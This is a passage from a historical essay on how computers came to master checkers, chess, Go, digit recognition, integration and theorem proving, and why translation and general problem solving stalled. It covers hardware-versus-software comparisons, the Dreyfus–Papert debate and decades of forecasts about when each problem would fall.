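For a longer comparison, Hippke matched Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, against Stockfish 13 on a modern computer, with equal computing resources. Rebel drew 18 of the 1,911 games and lost the rest. From this result, he estimated a rating gap of 941 ± 63 points.

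| Program | Rating on a 1994 Pentium | Rating on a modern computer |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2415 | 2689 |
| Stockfish 13 | Not tested | 3630 |

Running the same version of the chess program Rebel with about 200 times as much computing raised its rating by 274 points. Hippke therefore attributed 23% of the total 1,215-point gain to hardware and 77% to software.

The split changes if the better program is added before the faster computer. In another of Hippke's experiments, Stockfish 8 had a rating of 2802 when it searched about 68,000 positions a move, fewer than the 90,000 he assumed for Rebel on the Pentium. If that rating is a fair substitute for the missing entry in the table, the new program adds at least 387 points on the old computer. That leaves up to 828 points, or about two thirds of the total, for hardware. Both splits are valid, because better programs gain more from a faster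 computer and part of the improvement therefore comes from the combination.

Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) shows why extra computing helps a fixed program less and less. He played Stockfish 8 against copies of itself with half as much computing, then halved it again, and so on. Each row here has eight times as much computing as the one above:

| Positions searched per move | Rating | Average gain per doubling since the previous row |
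|---|---|---|
| 4,300 | 1903 | |
| 34,100 | 2716 | 271 |
| 273,100 | 3030 | 105 |
| 2,184,500 | 3240 | 70 |
| 17,476,400 | 3302 | 21 |

The rule of 70 to 80 points per doubling holds for only part of this range. Ratings in the historical record rose more steadily because programmers kept replacing the program before its gains ran out. This also explains why hardware accounts for a smaller share of the improvement over longer periods when the test keeps the old program. Hippke estimated that share at about 50% over ten years and 22% over 25.

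Running a modern program on an old computer gives a more concrete measure of software progress. Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) estimated that Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, could have reached Kasparov's level on an ordinary PC from 1994. Hippke moved the date to 1997 after comparing measured search speeds. PC programs did not actually reach that level until about 2006, so software improvements were worth about ten years of hardware progress.

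Programmers achieved much of this by reducing the computing needed for deeper search. In *tests of stockfish1.9.1 against new stockfish with a single core*, a forum test by jkominek, Stockfish 17.1, released in 2025, played matches of 648 games. It played about as well with a ten-ply search as with a limit of 8,192 positions a move, and nearly as well with an eleven-ply search as with a limit of 16,384. Searching one ply deeper therefore takes roughly twice as much computing at these depths, compared with six times in the older estimate. Most of the saving comes from not searching every line to the full depth.

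These comparisons count only the computing used during play, so they understate hardware's role in programs that learn. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that KataGo can play at a strong amateur level on a single processor core while examining only one position per move. Older Go programs could not reach that level even on large clusters. By this measure, nearly all the gain came from software, but training KataGo's network on the hardware of twenty years earlier would not have been practical.

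### The checkers databases, recomputed

The Alberta team took seven years, from 1989 to 1996, to compute results for all 444 billion checkers positions with eight or fewer pieces. In 2001 they recomputed them in a month, 84 times as fast. But the team's own accounts give different dates for the end of the first computation. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in 2003 that it ended in 1993, while the University of Alberta's *Project Milestones* gives 1994. If it ended in 1993, the speedup is closer to 50.

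Both figures compare elapsed time on a changing number of processors, which peaked at more than 200 in 1992, so they do not isolate the speed of each machine. Still, the difference mattered for what the team could attempt. The databases for up to ten pieces contain 88 times as many positions as the first set, so even if the first computation took only four years, the larger one would have taken about 350 years at the same pace.

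The team's first attempt to solve checkers failed in 1997, and they paused the project. They resumed in 2001 because computers had become much faster. By June 2003 they had results for 13 trillion positions, including every position with nine pieces.

The proof required faster computers, but the team also needed new methods for storing compressed results, choosing which positions to search and handling repeated positions.

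### Retraining the 1989 digit network

For character recognition, a faster computer does not by itself make a program more accurate. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy retrained Yann LeCun's 1989 network for reading ZIP code digits. Training took about 90 seconds on his laptop, some 3,000 times as fast as on the original computer. The retrained network misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, or 4.1%, compared with 5% in 1989. This small difference may come from the data, since the original digits were unavailable and Karpathy used a later collection.

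He then changed the training method in steps, without making the network larger:

| Training method | Test digits misread |
|---|---|
| His reproduction of the 1989 method | 82 |
| New measure of error, suited to choosing among ten classes | 87 |
| Newer rule for adjusting the weights | 72 |
| Training images shifted by up to one pixel, and more passes through the data | 43 |
| Randomly switching off some units during training, with a simpler response function in each unit | 32 |

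Shifting the images helped most, because each shifted digit was in effect a new training example and made it harder for the network to memorize the originals. By itself, the new error measure made the result slightly worse, because the network learned its training digits perfectly but read new ones no better.

More data also helped. With the original method and 50,000 training digits instead of 7,291, the network misread 54 digits. With the modern methods and the larger collection, it misread 24.

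Karpathy found that training the original version for longer did not help much. The modern methods, though, needed 80 passes through the data instead of 23, which would have taken more than ten days in 1989. Faster hardware can also speed up software progress, because a researcher who can test an idea in minutes can try many more ideas than one who must wait several days. Neither the modern methods nor the longer training makes the finished network slower at reading a digit. Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023), a set of teaching notebooks, has students repeat the exercise, also without slowing the finished network.

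### Symbolic integration

Hardware mattered least in symbolic integration. Slagle's SAINT had no method for partial fractions, so on a much faster computer it would only have run out of transformations sooner. SAINT also could not have proved that an integral has no elementary form, because that required the mathematics of Liouville and Risch.

Faster computers made the methods more convenient. Most of SIN's speed advantage over SAINT, for example, came from faster execution. But faster computers will not fill the gaps in FriCAS, because programmers still have to write the missing parts of Risch's procedure.

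### Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", machine learning researcher Richard Sutton argued that general methods that take advantage of growing computing power eventually outperform others by a large margin. He named two, search and learning. He wrote that researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helped at first but later held back progress. His examples included chess, where deep search beat programs designed around human understanding, and Go, where search and learning from self-play did the same twenty years later.

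Sutton's essay is about which kinds of algorithm benefit from more computing. He did not claim that the same algorithm only needs a faster computer. Hippke read the essay as claiming that clever algorithms contribute a factor of two or less. The chess tests would refute that claim, since Stockfish alone gained a factor of about 30 in eight years.

Go supports this version of his argument. Programmers spent thirty years refining influence functions and rules about groups, and general methods then overtook them. But someone had to invent those methods. With faster computers in 1998, Go programmers would still have needed the idea of replacing their evaluation functions with random playouts, and Monte Carlo tree search did not appear until 2006. It could make good use of computing power that earlier programs had largely wasted. AlphaGo later needed much more computing power. Thompson and colleagues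 roughly estimate that it used 7,500 times as much against Lee Sedol as Deep Blue had used against Kasparov.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton that successful learning systems still contain a good deal of human design. He pointed to convolutional networks, the type LeCun used for digits. Their designers build in the assumption that an object remains the same when it moves across the image, and in LeNet-5 they did this with shared weights. His point weakens the claim that researchers should leave human knowledge out, although the knowledge built into these networks is about images in general, and LeNet-5 still learned the shapes of the digits.

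Checkers partly supports Sutton's argument. Chinook relied on deep search, as he would predict, but its hand-tuned weights worked better than the ones its developers tried to learn automatically. Symbolic integration is a clearer exception, because its complete procedure came from specialized mathematics. Sutton could reply that general learning methods will eventually overtake that procedure, but since he set no date, he could say the same about any counterexample.

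In its work on measuring efficiency, OpenAI argued that new algorithms probably account for a larger share of the progress when a capability first appears than they do later, because they may have reduced the computation it needs from an impossible amount to a merely large one. In such cases, a percentage split between hardware and software has little meaning. A program that loses every game has no measurable rating. Hippke ran into this problem when he first tested Rebel, which lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish.

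## What the mastered problems shared and the stalled ones lacked

Faster computers do not explain why these six problems in particular were mastered, because researchers working on translation and general problem solving had the same machines and their early programs stopped improving. The table compares the six cases on the features that people most often suggest as explanations. "Outside knowledge" means facts not contained in the task statement.

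| Problem | Mastery reached | Original method | Exact goal | Automatic check | Outside knowledge | Steady gains from more computing or data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Play above the best humans; weakly solved | Scaled up for play; new methods for the proof | Yes | Yes, at the end of a game | None | Yes |
| Chess | Play above the best humans | Scaled up; learned evaluation came later | Yes | Yes, at the end of a game | None | Yes |
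| Go | Play above the best humans, outside specially prepared attacks | Replaced twice | Yes | Yes, on a filled board | None | Only after 2006 |
| Character recognition | Routine use with a small residue | Replaced | No | Only against people's labels or a list of valid answers | Address directories, grammars | Yes, with learned features |
| Symbolic integration | Procedure for every case, incomplete in software | Replaced | Yes | Yes for an answer; no for "no answer exists" | Mathematical theorems | No |
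| Theorem proving | Partial | Mostly replaced | Yes, once someone formalizes the statement | Yes, at every step | Earlier theorems | Little until learned search |

Checkers and chess were the only problems in which a larger version of the first program's method overtook the best humans. No feature in the last five columns has the same entry in all six rows, so none can be a simple requirement for mastery.

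### The Georgetown demonstration

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. The program used six rules and a dictionary of 250 word stems and endings to translate more than 60 sentences, mostly on organic chemistry (Hutchins, 2004, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*).

Each dictionary entry had one or two English equivalents and some numerical codes. The program compared the codes of neighboring entries to choose an equivalent or to swap two words. The Russian stem *ugl-*, for example, can mean "coal" or "angle", and the program chose "angle" if the ending was *-a* and "coal" if it was *-ya*. Another rule then translated the ending *-a* as "of" and moved it in front, so *ugla* became "of angle".

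These rules checked only adjacent items. None of the sentences contained a negative, a question or a second clause, and the program did not distinguish nouns from verbs. For the sentences on general subjects, which the reporters liked best, the linguist Paul Garvin had written entries and codes to fit those sentences. More entries of this kind would only have let the program translate more prepared sentences. A newspaper nevertheless reported that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, which is 80 times the demonstration's vocabulary with about 17 times as many rules. Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* reports that Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, was more careful on one point, saying that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other.

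Georgetown received money for a full-scale project in 1956. Its researchers studied the 1954 coding for a few months and abandoned it.

Ten years after the demonstration, the output of working systems read worse than the demonstration's had. ALPAC (1966), a committee advising the US government, printed four systems' versions of a Russian article on space biology. One turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets", and another printed several English choices for almost every word. In a test on physics texts, readers of unedited machine output were 21% slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Correcting the output took as long as translating from scratch. The committee called the early samples "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins objects that comparing a showcase with full-scale systems was unfair, but the showcase had created the expectations that those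 systems failed to meet.

ALPAC's report is widely credited with ending nearly all US government support for the field for more than two decades, as Language Log's *These can be aptly compared with the challenges, problems, and insights* recounts. Victor Yngve, a translation researcher at MIT, had told the committee that he expected fully automatic translation to work some day. But he thought the machine would first have to understand the text, and nobody knew how to make it do so.

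Machines now translate about as well as many professionals, using methods not derived from the 1954 rules. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) examined the field's annual contest, in which annotators mark the errors in each system's output and in a human translation of the same text. The human version ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024, when it came eighth of 15 for English to Spanish.

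That is a weaker comparison with human ability than it sounds, because the contest uses commissioned translations, not the best that people can produce. Between 19% and 87% of the human segments contained an error, depending on the language pair. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) also found that machines had overtaken the human version in accuracy but not in fluency.

Translation methods had changed greatly by 2026. In a contest entry that year, *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a series of candidate translations for each passage, then compare them in pairs and vote for the best. Comparing every pair among ten candidates would take 45 comparisons. The system covered 23 translation directions, and it can consider more candidates with a faster computer or a larger budget.

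### The General Problem Solver and SHRDLU

After the Logic Theorist, Newell, Shaw and Simon began the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957. They wanted to separate a general method of solving problems from knowledge of any particular subject. GPS compared the current situation with the goal, found a difference, and looked up an action that reduces that kind of difference. If it could not yet take the action, it set a new goal of making the action possible.

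In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With three discs, the most important difference between the starting position and the goal is that the largest disc is on the wrong peg. GPS cannot move it while the other two are on top, so it first sets the goal of moving those two to the spare peg. The same method works for the smaller stack, and the puzzle takes seven moves.

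People had to describe each puzzle to the General Problem Solver (GPS) as a set of objects and actions, list the differences that mattered, and supply the table that linked differences to actions. In the Tower of Hanoi, most of the insight lies in knowing that the largest disc comes first. Dreyfus argued that such programs lacked this ability to tell what is essential in a problem from what is not. By the late 1960s GPS had solved about eleven kinds of problem, all of them small, and its developers moved on to other work.

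Language models have come closer than GPS did to its goal of solving problems of every kind. People can now give a model a problem in ordinary English, without supplying the table of differences that GPS needed. A model that OpenAI described as general-purpose disproved the long-held belief about Erdős's unit distances. Such models still fail unpredictably, and nobody has a method that solves every problem it accepts.

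Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, written at MIT between 1968 and 1970, took typed English instructions for a simulated robot arm that moved blocks around a simulated table. It could find a block taller than the one it was holding, work out what "it" referred to, and explain why it had made an earlier move. If someone asked for "the pyramid" when there were several, it replied that it did not know which one they meant.

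SHRDLU converted each sentence into a small program. "A red block bigger than the green one" became a search through the list of objects for one that was a block, was red and was bigger than the green one. This worked because the list contained every object and every fact about it. Winograd had to write a procedure for the meaning of each word, and he later recalled working through the famous published dialogue line by line. The program would probably answer questions similar to those in the dialogue, but nobody had tried to make it usable by strangers.

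Outside such a closed world, understanding a sentence can depend on facts that nobody thinks to write down. Suppose Ann wants to give Ben a kite, and a friend says, "He has one already. He'll make you take it back." A child knows that "it" is the new kite, because people return presents they don't need. Programs written in the early 1970s to understand children's stories failed when they needed this kind of common sense.

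Language models in 2026 routinely handle such sentences and converse about far more than blocks. They learned from enormous amounts of text instead of relying on procedures for each word. Moving real objects is a separate problem that did not arise in SHRDLU, because its blocks could not slip or fall unexpectedly.

In all three projects, people had to do new work for each extension, and the work did not get easier. Georgetown's linguists wrote more codes, GPS needed another table, and Winograd wrote more procedures. Belle, by contrast, played better in almost every kind of chess position when it searched one ply deeper.

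### Hard cases for each explanation

Go is the hardest case for the idea that an exact goal leads to mastery. Its rules are as exact as those of chess, but its programs stayed weak for almost forty years after Zobrist's. No program made good use of the exact goal until random playouts replaced the evaluation function.

A problem can be mastered without an exact goal. Nobody has a formal definition of a handwritten 4, so researchers used digits that people had labeled. This was enough because people agree about most digits and can easily label thousands of them. The postal machines also passed doubtful addresses to people, so they did not need rules that covered every unclear digit.

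Labeled examples did not produce quick success by themselves. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt trained simple networks called perceptrons to classify patterns. In 1969 Papert and his MIT colleague Marvin Minsky wrote that perceptrons "work quite well on very simple problems but deteriorate very rapidly" on harder ones. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, by Dreyfus and Dreyfus, reports that they also suspected networks with more layers would be no better. LeCun's digit reader had more layers. Papert had accused Dreyfus of mistaking the failure of one algorithm for the failure of all, and he came close to the same mistake here, although he and Minsky called their suspicion an intuitive judgment that needed research.

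Theorem proving is evidence against the importance of automatic checking. Programs could check proofs perfectly in the 1950s, yet provers advanced slowly for decades. Checking confirms a finished proof but doesn't show whether a partial one is promising. A program can learn from the results of random games of Go, but it learns almost nothing from failed proof searches, because they all end the same way. AlphaProof worked on easier problems and variants, so some of its searches produced proofs that the checker could confirm.

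Some problems required outside knowledge, which delayed progress but did not prevent it. Reading mail required knowing where streets are, and the Postal Service already had that information in a directory. Translation requires knowledge that no directory contains, and systems came close to human quality only after they could learn much of it from text.

Steady gains from more computing power or data best explain which problems were mastered and which stalled, with the clear exception of symbolic integration. But these gains depend on the method as well as the problem. Faster computers did little for Go programs that used influence functions. A researcher who saw this could have concluded that the method was at its limit, but not that other methods would also fail at Go.

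### Dreyfus's four areas

All these explanations come from people who knew the outcomes. In 1965, when almost none of the outcomes were known, Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four areas and argued that programs on digital computers could succeed in only two of them.

| Area | His examples | Programs he thought possible | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Associative: meaning and context don't matter | Memory games, mazes by trial and error, word-by-word translation | Yes | Correct |
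| II. Non-formal: meaning depends on unstated context | Translating natural language, recognizing varied and distorted patterns, riddles | None | Wrong for handwriting and largely for translation |
| III. Simple formal: explicit rules and manageable calculation | Checkers, theorems in decidable logic, reading a typed page | Yes | Correct, though checkers took until the 1990s |
| IV. Complex formal: explicit rules, but too many possibilities | Chess, Go, theorems in undecidable mathematics | Only to a small extent | Wrong for chess and Go; increasingly wrong for theorems |

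He correctly expected success in two areas but wrongly expected failure in two others. The order he predicted was also only roughly right. Logic and typed print came first, as he would have predicted, but chess (Area IV) followed checkers (Area III) by about three years, and handwritten addresses (Area II) came before Go (Area IV).

In *Alchemy and AI*, a set of course slides, Wollowski (2024) judged that neural networks outperformed people in three of the four fields in which Dreyfus had seen stagnation (games, translation and pattern recognition) but not in the fourth, problem solving. That was a generous assessment of machine translation in 2024, and two years later problem solving was no longer such a clear exception.

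Dreyfus's line between Areas III and IV works much better for complete solutions than for strong play. Researchers have solved checkers but not chess or Go. They have a decision procedure for propositional logic, but none can exist for first-order logic. His term "completely calculable" correctly separates these cases. But he wrongly assumed that a program had to calculate a game completely, or think as people do, to play it well.

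Neural networks resemble the "entirely different" computers that Dreyfus said his other two areas would need, since they recognize patterns without explicit rules. A defender could argue that they are those computers, but Dreyfus explicitly ruled out digital computers, and all these networks run on them. Deep Blue, which had no neural network, is also a counterexample.

### Papert's reply on chess and checkers

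Papert concentrated on the boundary between checkers and chess because Dreyfus had described it in most detail. Dreyfus claimed that a checkers program could examine every possibility as many as twenty moves ahead, so it did not have to discard any. Papert showed that this was impossible for the computers of the time. Even with five legal moves in each position, twenty ply gives about 95 trillion lines. At one line per microsecond, the program would need three years for each move.

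Without that claim, the remaining difference was between limiting how deep a program searches and limiting how many moves it considers. Papert pointed out that a program can do both to any degree. Greenblatt's chess program, for instance, could examine every move near the top of its tree and only plausible ones further down. Papert also suspected that checkers programs were ahead partly because Samuel had worked on his program for so long.

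Later history mostly supports Papert, since alpha-beta search with a hand-tuned formula beat the best humans at both games. But a difference of degree can still matter a great deal. The proof for chess remains unfinished, and knowing that two games differ only in degree is not enough to predict how much longer the harder one will take.

Papert proposed sorting obstacles instead of activities. Some tasks are impossible for any finite machine, some await a better theory, some cost too much, and some lack enough skilled people. His scheme fits the cases better than Dreyfus's areas, because an obstacle can disappear while the activity stays the same. Go needed a new idea in 2006 and a great deal of computing ten years later. Papert could also misjudge an obstacle. He thought the remaining problems of print readers were entirely economic, which was plausible for type but not for handwriting.

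### Two objections to the comparison

One objection is that anyone who picks winners and losers afterward can find something that separates them. Adding three failures to the six successes does not solve this, because those failures are famous for having stalled. Papert made a similar complaint about Dreyfus, who took most of his examples from a single 1963 anthology of the earliest programs.

Dreyfus's table is a better test because he drew it up in advance, although he chose its examples to illustrate his theory. Another test is to change the date of the comparison. In 2000, machines had mastered checkers and chess, but not Go, translation or much handwriting recognition. A careful observer might have concluded that machines master problems with exact rules and few legal moves. But machines mastered Go by 2016, and they have improved greatly at translation and handwriting, which have no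 exact rules. Today's list of factors could fail in the same way, because "stalled" often means only that nobody has yet found a method that works.

The other objection is that "exact goal" may just mean "turned out to be easy". This would be serious if people judged whether a goal was exact only after seeing which programs succeeded, but they can judge it beforehand by asking whether someone can write a short procedure that recognizes success. Shannon could do that for chess in 1950, and anyone could have done it for Go, although Go programs then struggled for decades.

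Nobody can yet measure the quality of translations reliably. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that agreement among human judges varies widely with the language pair, the kind of text and how they mark errors. Automatic scores, which usually compare a machine's translation with a human one, have worse faults. Kim and colleagues replaced names in the human version, such as Vicente Siso with Pablo Picasso, and scored the same machine translations again. A widely used score based on matching letters rose in 98% of cases, and even the best of the five scores they tested this way rose in 23%.

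Having an exact goal is not the same as being easy, since Go had an exact goal and was hard, while translation has none and was mastered anyway. The phrase "needs little outside knowledge" is more open to the objection that it only means "easy", because how much knowledge a task seems to need depends on what someone has already collected. Reading addresses seems to need little outside knowledge now, but it would not have seemed that way before the Postal Service compiled its directory.

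## Forecasts of when these problems would be mastered

Dreyfus attached no dates to his four areas. Other people named dates, usually ten years ahead. The best-known example is Herbert Simon's speech on 14 November 1957 at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) made four predictions for the next ten years, two of them about chess and theorem proving.

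### Ten years for chess, theorems and checkers

Conversable Economist's blog post *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the speech at length. The speech predicted that within ten years a computer would "be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition", and that one would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". The other two predictions were about music and psychology.

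Simon and Newell based all four forecasts on existing programs and "the speed with which research in this field is progressing". They mentioned the Logic Theorist, a program that had learned to tell the letter A from an O, one that played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several that knew the rudiments of chess. They warned that such examples were still very few. In the extracts, they do not estimate how much work it would take to get from the rudiments of chess to beating the champion.

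No computer has ever held the world chess title, but the prediction made an exception for rules that bar computers from competing. If it came true when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, it took 40 years, four times the ten predicted. It is harder to say when the prediction about a theorem came true. EQP proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996, after 39 years, but people had already stated the conjecture, so the program did not "discover" it, and not everyone would call it important. If the theorem has to solve a famous problem, the prediction came true with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of 2026, after 69 years.

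According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticized the speech. Richard Bellman, who had introduced dynamic programming, responded with *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, in which he mockingly advised would-be prophets to follow a "Principle of Optimism" and never make negative predictions. Simon and Newell began their *Letter to the Editor—Reply* by listing his charges that their forecasts were "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist".

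In a 1965 paper, Bellman called it "safe to predict" that "within ten years, checkers will be a completely decidable game". *Thomas Ströhlein's Endgame Tables* (Haworth, 2020) reprints the paper.

Bellman's method was to separate reversible moves, such as moving a king, from irreversible ones, such as a capture. Positions linked by reversible moves form a group, and each irreversible move leads to another group. A program can solve the last groups first and then work backward. The Alberta team later built its endgame databases in much the same way.

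As a starting point, Bellman assumed that a program could recognize the result of any checkers position with five or more kings. He conceded that this was false for specially composed problems, but he expected bigger computers to remove the restriction. The proof came in 2007, after 42 years, and settled only the result from the starting position. If "completely decidable" means that a program can find the result of every position, the forecast has still not come true.

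In August 1968, at a party during a conference in Edinburgh, the Scottish chess champion, David Levy, beat John McCarthy in a casual game. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy recalled McCarthy's reply: "within ten years, I'm sure there'll be a computer program that can beat you." *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) gives a milder version, in which McCarthy only "thought" so.

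Levy bet McCarthy £500, more than half a year's salary for Levy, and their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side. Seymour Papert joined about a year later and offered to bet on five years, but Levy thought that would be unfair to Papert and insisted on ten. Another programmer then joined and Michie increased his stake, which brought the total to £1,250.

Levy won the deciding match in 1978. He lost one game of it after choosing a deliberately risky opening, so a program had beaten him within the ten years, but the bet was about a match. He won another bet for a further five years. In 1989 he lost to Deep Thought by four games to none, as he had predicted. That was 21 years after the first bet, compared with the ten McCarthy had forecast.

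In 1973, Levy correctly predicted that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years, but his longer-range forecast was too pessimistic about chess programs. He speculated that no program would become an International Master, his own title, before the turn of the century. By 1988, Deep Thought was beating grandmasters, who hold a higher title.

### A hundred years for Go

Two months after Deep Blue's victory, Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast in Princeton, told a reporter that it might be "a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go — maybe even longer". He pointed out that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months. In a 2016 article that Deccan Herald reprinted, the reporter called this the prevailing wisdom of the time. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than 19 years after Hut's forecast, about a fifth of the hundred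 years he had suggested.

Levy was also too pessimistic about Go. In HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, he wrote that he had correctly predicted that no program would win a match against a Go professional by 1994. After that, he told people that a program would not reach the world champion's level until about 2035.

In 2006 Bob Myers, who ran a website about Go, estimated when programs using the methods of chess would master Go. He told Taipei Times (2006) that scoring a Go position took about 100 times as long as scoring a chess position, and that the number of options grew four times as fast with every move. He estimated that Go would therefore need about 10²⁷ times as much computing as chess. If computers double in power every 18 months, the 90 doublings required will take until about 2140.

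In *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007), Deep Blue's designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, predicted that the search methods used in chess would master Go within ten years. He thought a newer way of skipping lines of play could reduce Go's effective branching factor to about the fourth root of 200, or 3.8, compared with the square root of 38, or 6.2, for chess with alpha-beta search alone. A search twelve ply deep would then need no more positions in Go than in chess. Scoring each final position might take a small search of up to a million positions, but he expected to be able to build a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue by 2017.

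Hsu predicted the date correctly, but AlphaGo relied on learned networks and Monte Carlo tree search instead of his method. He had suggested that Monte Carlo techniques "won't play a significant role" in beating the best humans, according to a May 2014 *Wired* article quoted in Infoproc's *The Mystery of Go* (2014).

In the same article, Rémi Coulom was asked when a machine would win without a handicap. Coulom had named Monte Carlo tree search, and his program Crazy Stone had just won with a four-stone handicap. "I think maybe ten years," he answered, adding that he did not like to make predictions. The reporter thought even that might be too optimistic. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015, about 19 months after Crazy Stone's win. DeepMind kept the result quiet until January 2016, when *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) announced it.

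In a comment on the Infoproc post, a reader asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning (learning from the results of play) on Go. This was close to the method later used to master the game, but he added that it would not match the best existing programs.

### Testing the apparent pattern

| Forecast | Made in | Years allowed | What settled it | Years taken | Ratio |
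|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer is chess champion (Simon and Newell) | 1957 | 10 | Deep Blue, 1997 | 40 | 4.0 |
| Important new theorem (Simon and Newell) | 1957 | 10 | Robbins conjecture, 1996, or Navier–Stokes, 2026 | 39 or 69 | 3.9 or 6.9 |
| Checkers decidable (Bellman) | 1965 | 10 | Proof of a draw, 2007 | 42 | 4.2 |
| Program beats Levy in a match (McCarthy) | 1968 | 10 | Deep Thought, 1989 | 21 | 2.1 |
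| No program at International Master level before 2000 (Levy) | 1973 | At least 27 | Deep Thought, 1988 | 15 | Under 0.6 |
| First postal encoding center no longer needed | 1994 | 10 | Still open in 2024 | Over 30 | Over 3.0 |
| Computer beats humans at Go (Hut) | 1997 | 100 | AlphaGo, 2016 | 19 | 0.2 |
| Champion-level Go machine (Hsu) | 2007 | 10 | AlphaGo, 2016 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Go win without a handicap (Coulom) | 2014 | 10 | AlphaGo, 2015 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

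Forecasts with ratios above 1 named too early a date, and most of them are near the top. People may expect success too soon when nobody has a workable method, and too late once somebody does. Coulom's forecast fits this pattern, since his own method became part of AlphaGo.

Several other forecasts do not fit the pattern. Seven years before Simon's speech, Shannon had described the kind of search that Deep Blue later used, and Bellman knew how to build the checkers databases. Mastery still took about four times as long as each man forecast, even though much of the method existed. In 1997 nobody had a workable method for Go, so the pattern implies that Hut's forecast should have been too short, but it was too long.

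The ratio would fall over time even if forecasters ignored methods. A forecaster who always answers "ten years" would have a ratio of 4 forty years before the event, 1 ten years before, and 0.2 two years before. Seven of the nine forecasts in the table were for exactly ten years, so a good part of the decline comes from how close to the event each one was made.

A better explanation for forecasts other than ten years is that people projected the recent past. In 1973, Levy cited the lack of conceptual progress over more than two decades. Hut based his forecast on programs that had stayed weak for thirty years. The same habit would explain why Simon and Newell, whose field had just produced its first successes, expected more to follow quickly. But a few famous forecasts can't establish this, because people tend to remember the ones that were badly wrong.

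### Why the dates were wrong

Forecasters often did not know how much searching a problem required. For chess endings with only kings and pawns, Bellman calculated that the kings could be placed in at most 64², or 4,096, ways for each arrangement of pawns, but he did not count the arrangements. He also gave no number of positions for checkers, where the Alberta team needed exact results for 39 trillion positions.

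Moravec (1998), in *Robot*, wrote that chess programs reached championship level through a handful of good ideas and especially through a ten-millionfold increase in the number of lines a machine could explore. That increase is about 23 doublings. At 18 months each, starting in 1957, they would have taken 35 years and put the champion's defeat in 1992. But in 1957 nobody knew the doubling time or the increase needed. Even someone who guessed that computers would keep improving could not have known whether chess needed a thousand times as much searching or a billion times as much.

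When a problem is mastered also depends on how many people work on it, which a forecaster cannot tell from the problem itself. ChessBase's *Forget chess* counted more than a hundred teams that had worked on chess over fifty years, while Go programming was newer. Levy thought that annual tournaments, which began in 1970, did the most to improve chess programs, because programmers talked during the games and went home with each other's ideas. Checkers had no comparable community, which University of Alberta researchers attribute to the belief that Samuel had solved the game.

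The effort put into a problem can also increase suddenly. Levy said he was wrong about Go because he had not foreseen that Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, would decide to work on the game. In 2014 a reader of the Infoproc post had written that Go was hard to predict because so little money went into it.

Levy had also expected slow progress in Go because strong players often say that one side has "better shape" but can't explain what that means. He assumed that programmers therefore could not give a program the knowledge it needed. He was right that players struggle to explain what they know, as Samuel had found with checkers masters, but AlphaGo learned from positions and results, so nobody had to explain it. McCarthy had made a similar assumption about chess. When he paid Levy in 1978, he wrote that he did not mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to win the bet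 for him and was sorry that brute force had made all the real progress.

Myers's calculation is different because he stated his assumption that the Go program would use the methods of chess programs. AlphaGo does not refute his date for such a program, but it shows that nobody should have used that date as a forecast for Go in general.

In 1994 The Salt Lake Tribune reported that the Postal Service's first remote encoding center, in Salt Lake City, where employees read mail that machines could not, was expected to last ten years. Reading machines improved, and the agency closed the 54 other centers. But a center is needed until machines can read nearly all the mail. In 2015 more than 1,600 employees in Salt Lake City still processed two billion images, partly because machines were worse at reading packages than letters. The center was hiring in early 2016 and was still open eight years later.

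### Chess ratings and expert opinion

Chess programs had numerical ratings, so forecasters could extend the trend instead of relying on judgment. In 1986 Levy did this with ratings from 1967 to 1985. According to a newsgroup message quoted by Hyatt (1993), his trend line reached the world champion's level in 1994, while 43 experts and players asked in 1989 gave an average date of 2005.

Levy later wrote that his article had predicted 1997. The 1993 message is better evidence because it was written before Kasparov lost. The comparison also depends on which match counts as the outcome. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, but the best evidence that ordinary programs were stronger than the champion is Kramnik's defeat in 2006.

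| Forecast | Date predicted | Error if 1997 counts | Error if 2006 counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy's trend, 1986 | 1994 | 3 years too early | 12 years too early |
| Average of 43 experts, 1989 | 2005 | 8 years too late | 1 year too early |

The forecast from the trend was more accurate for the first lost match, but the experts were more accurate about when programs would be clearly stronger, so this comparison cannot show that either approach is better.

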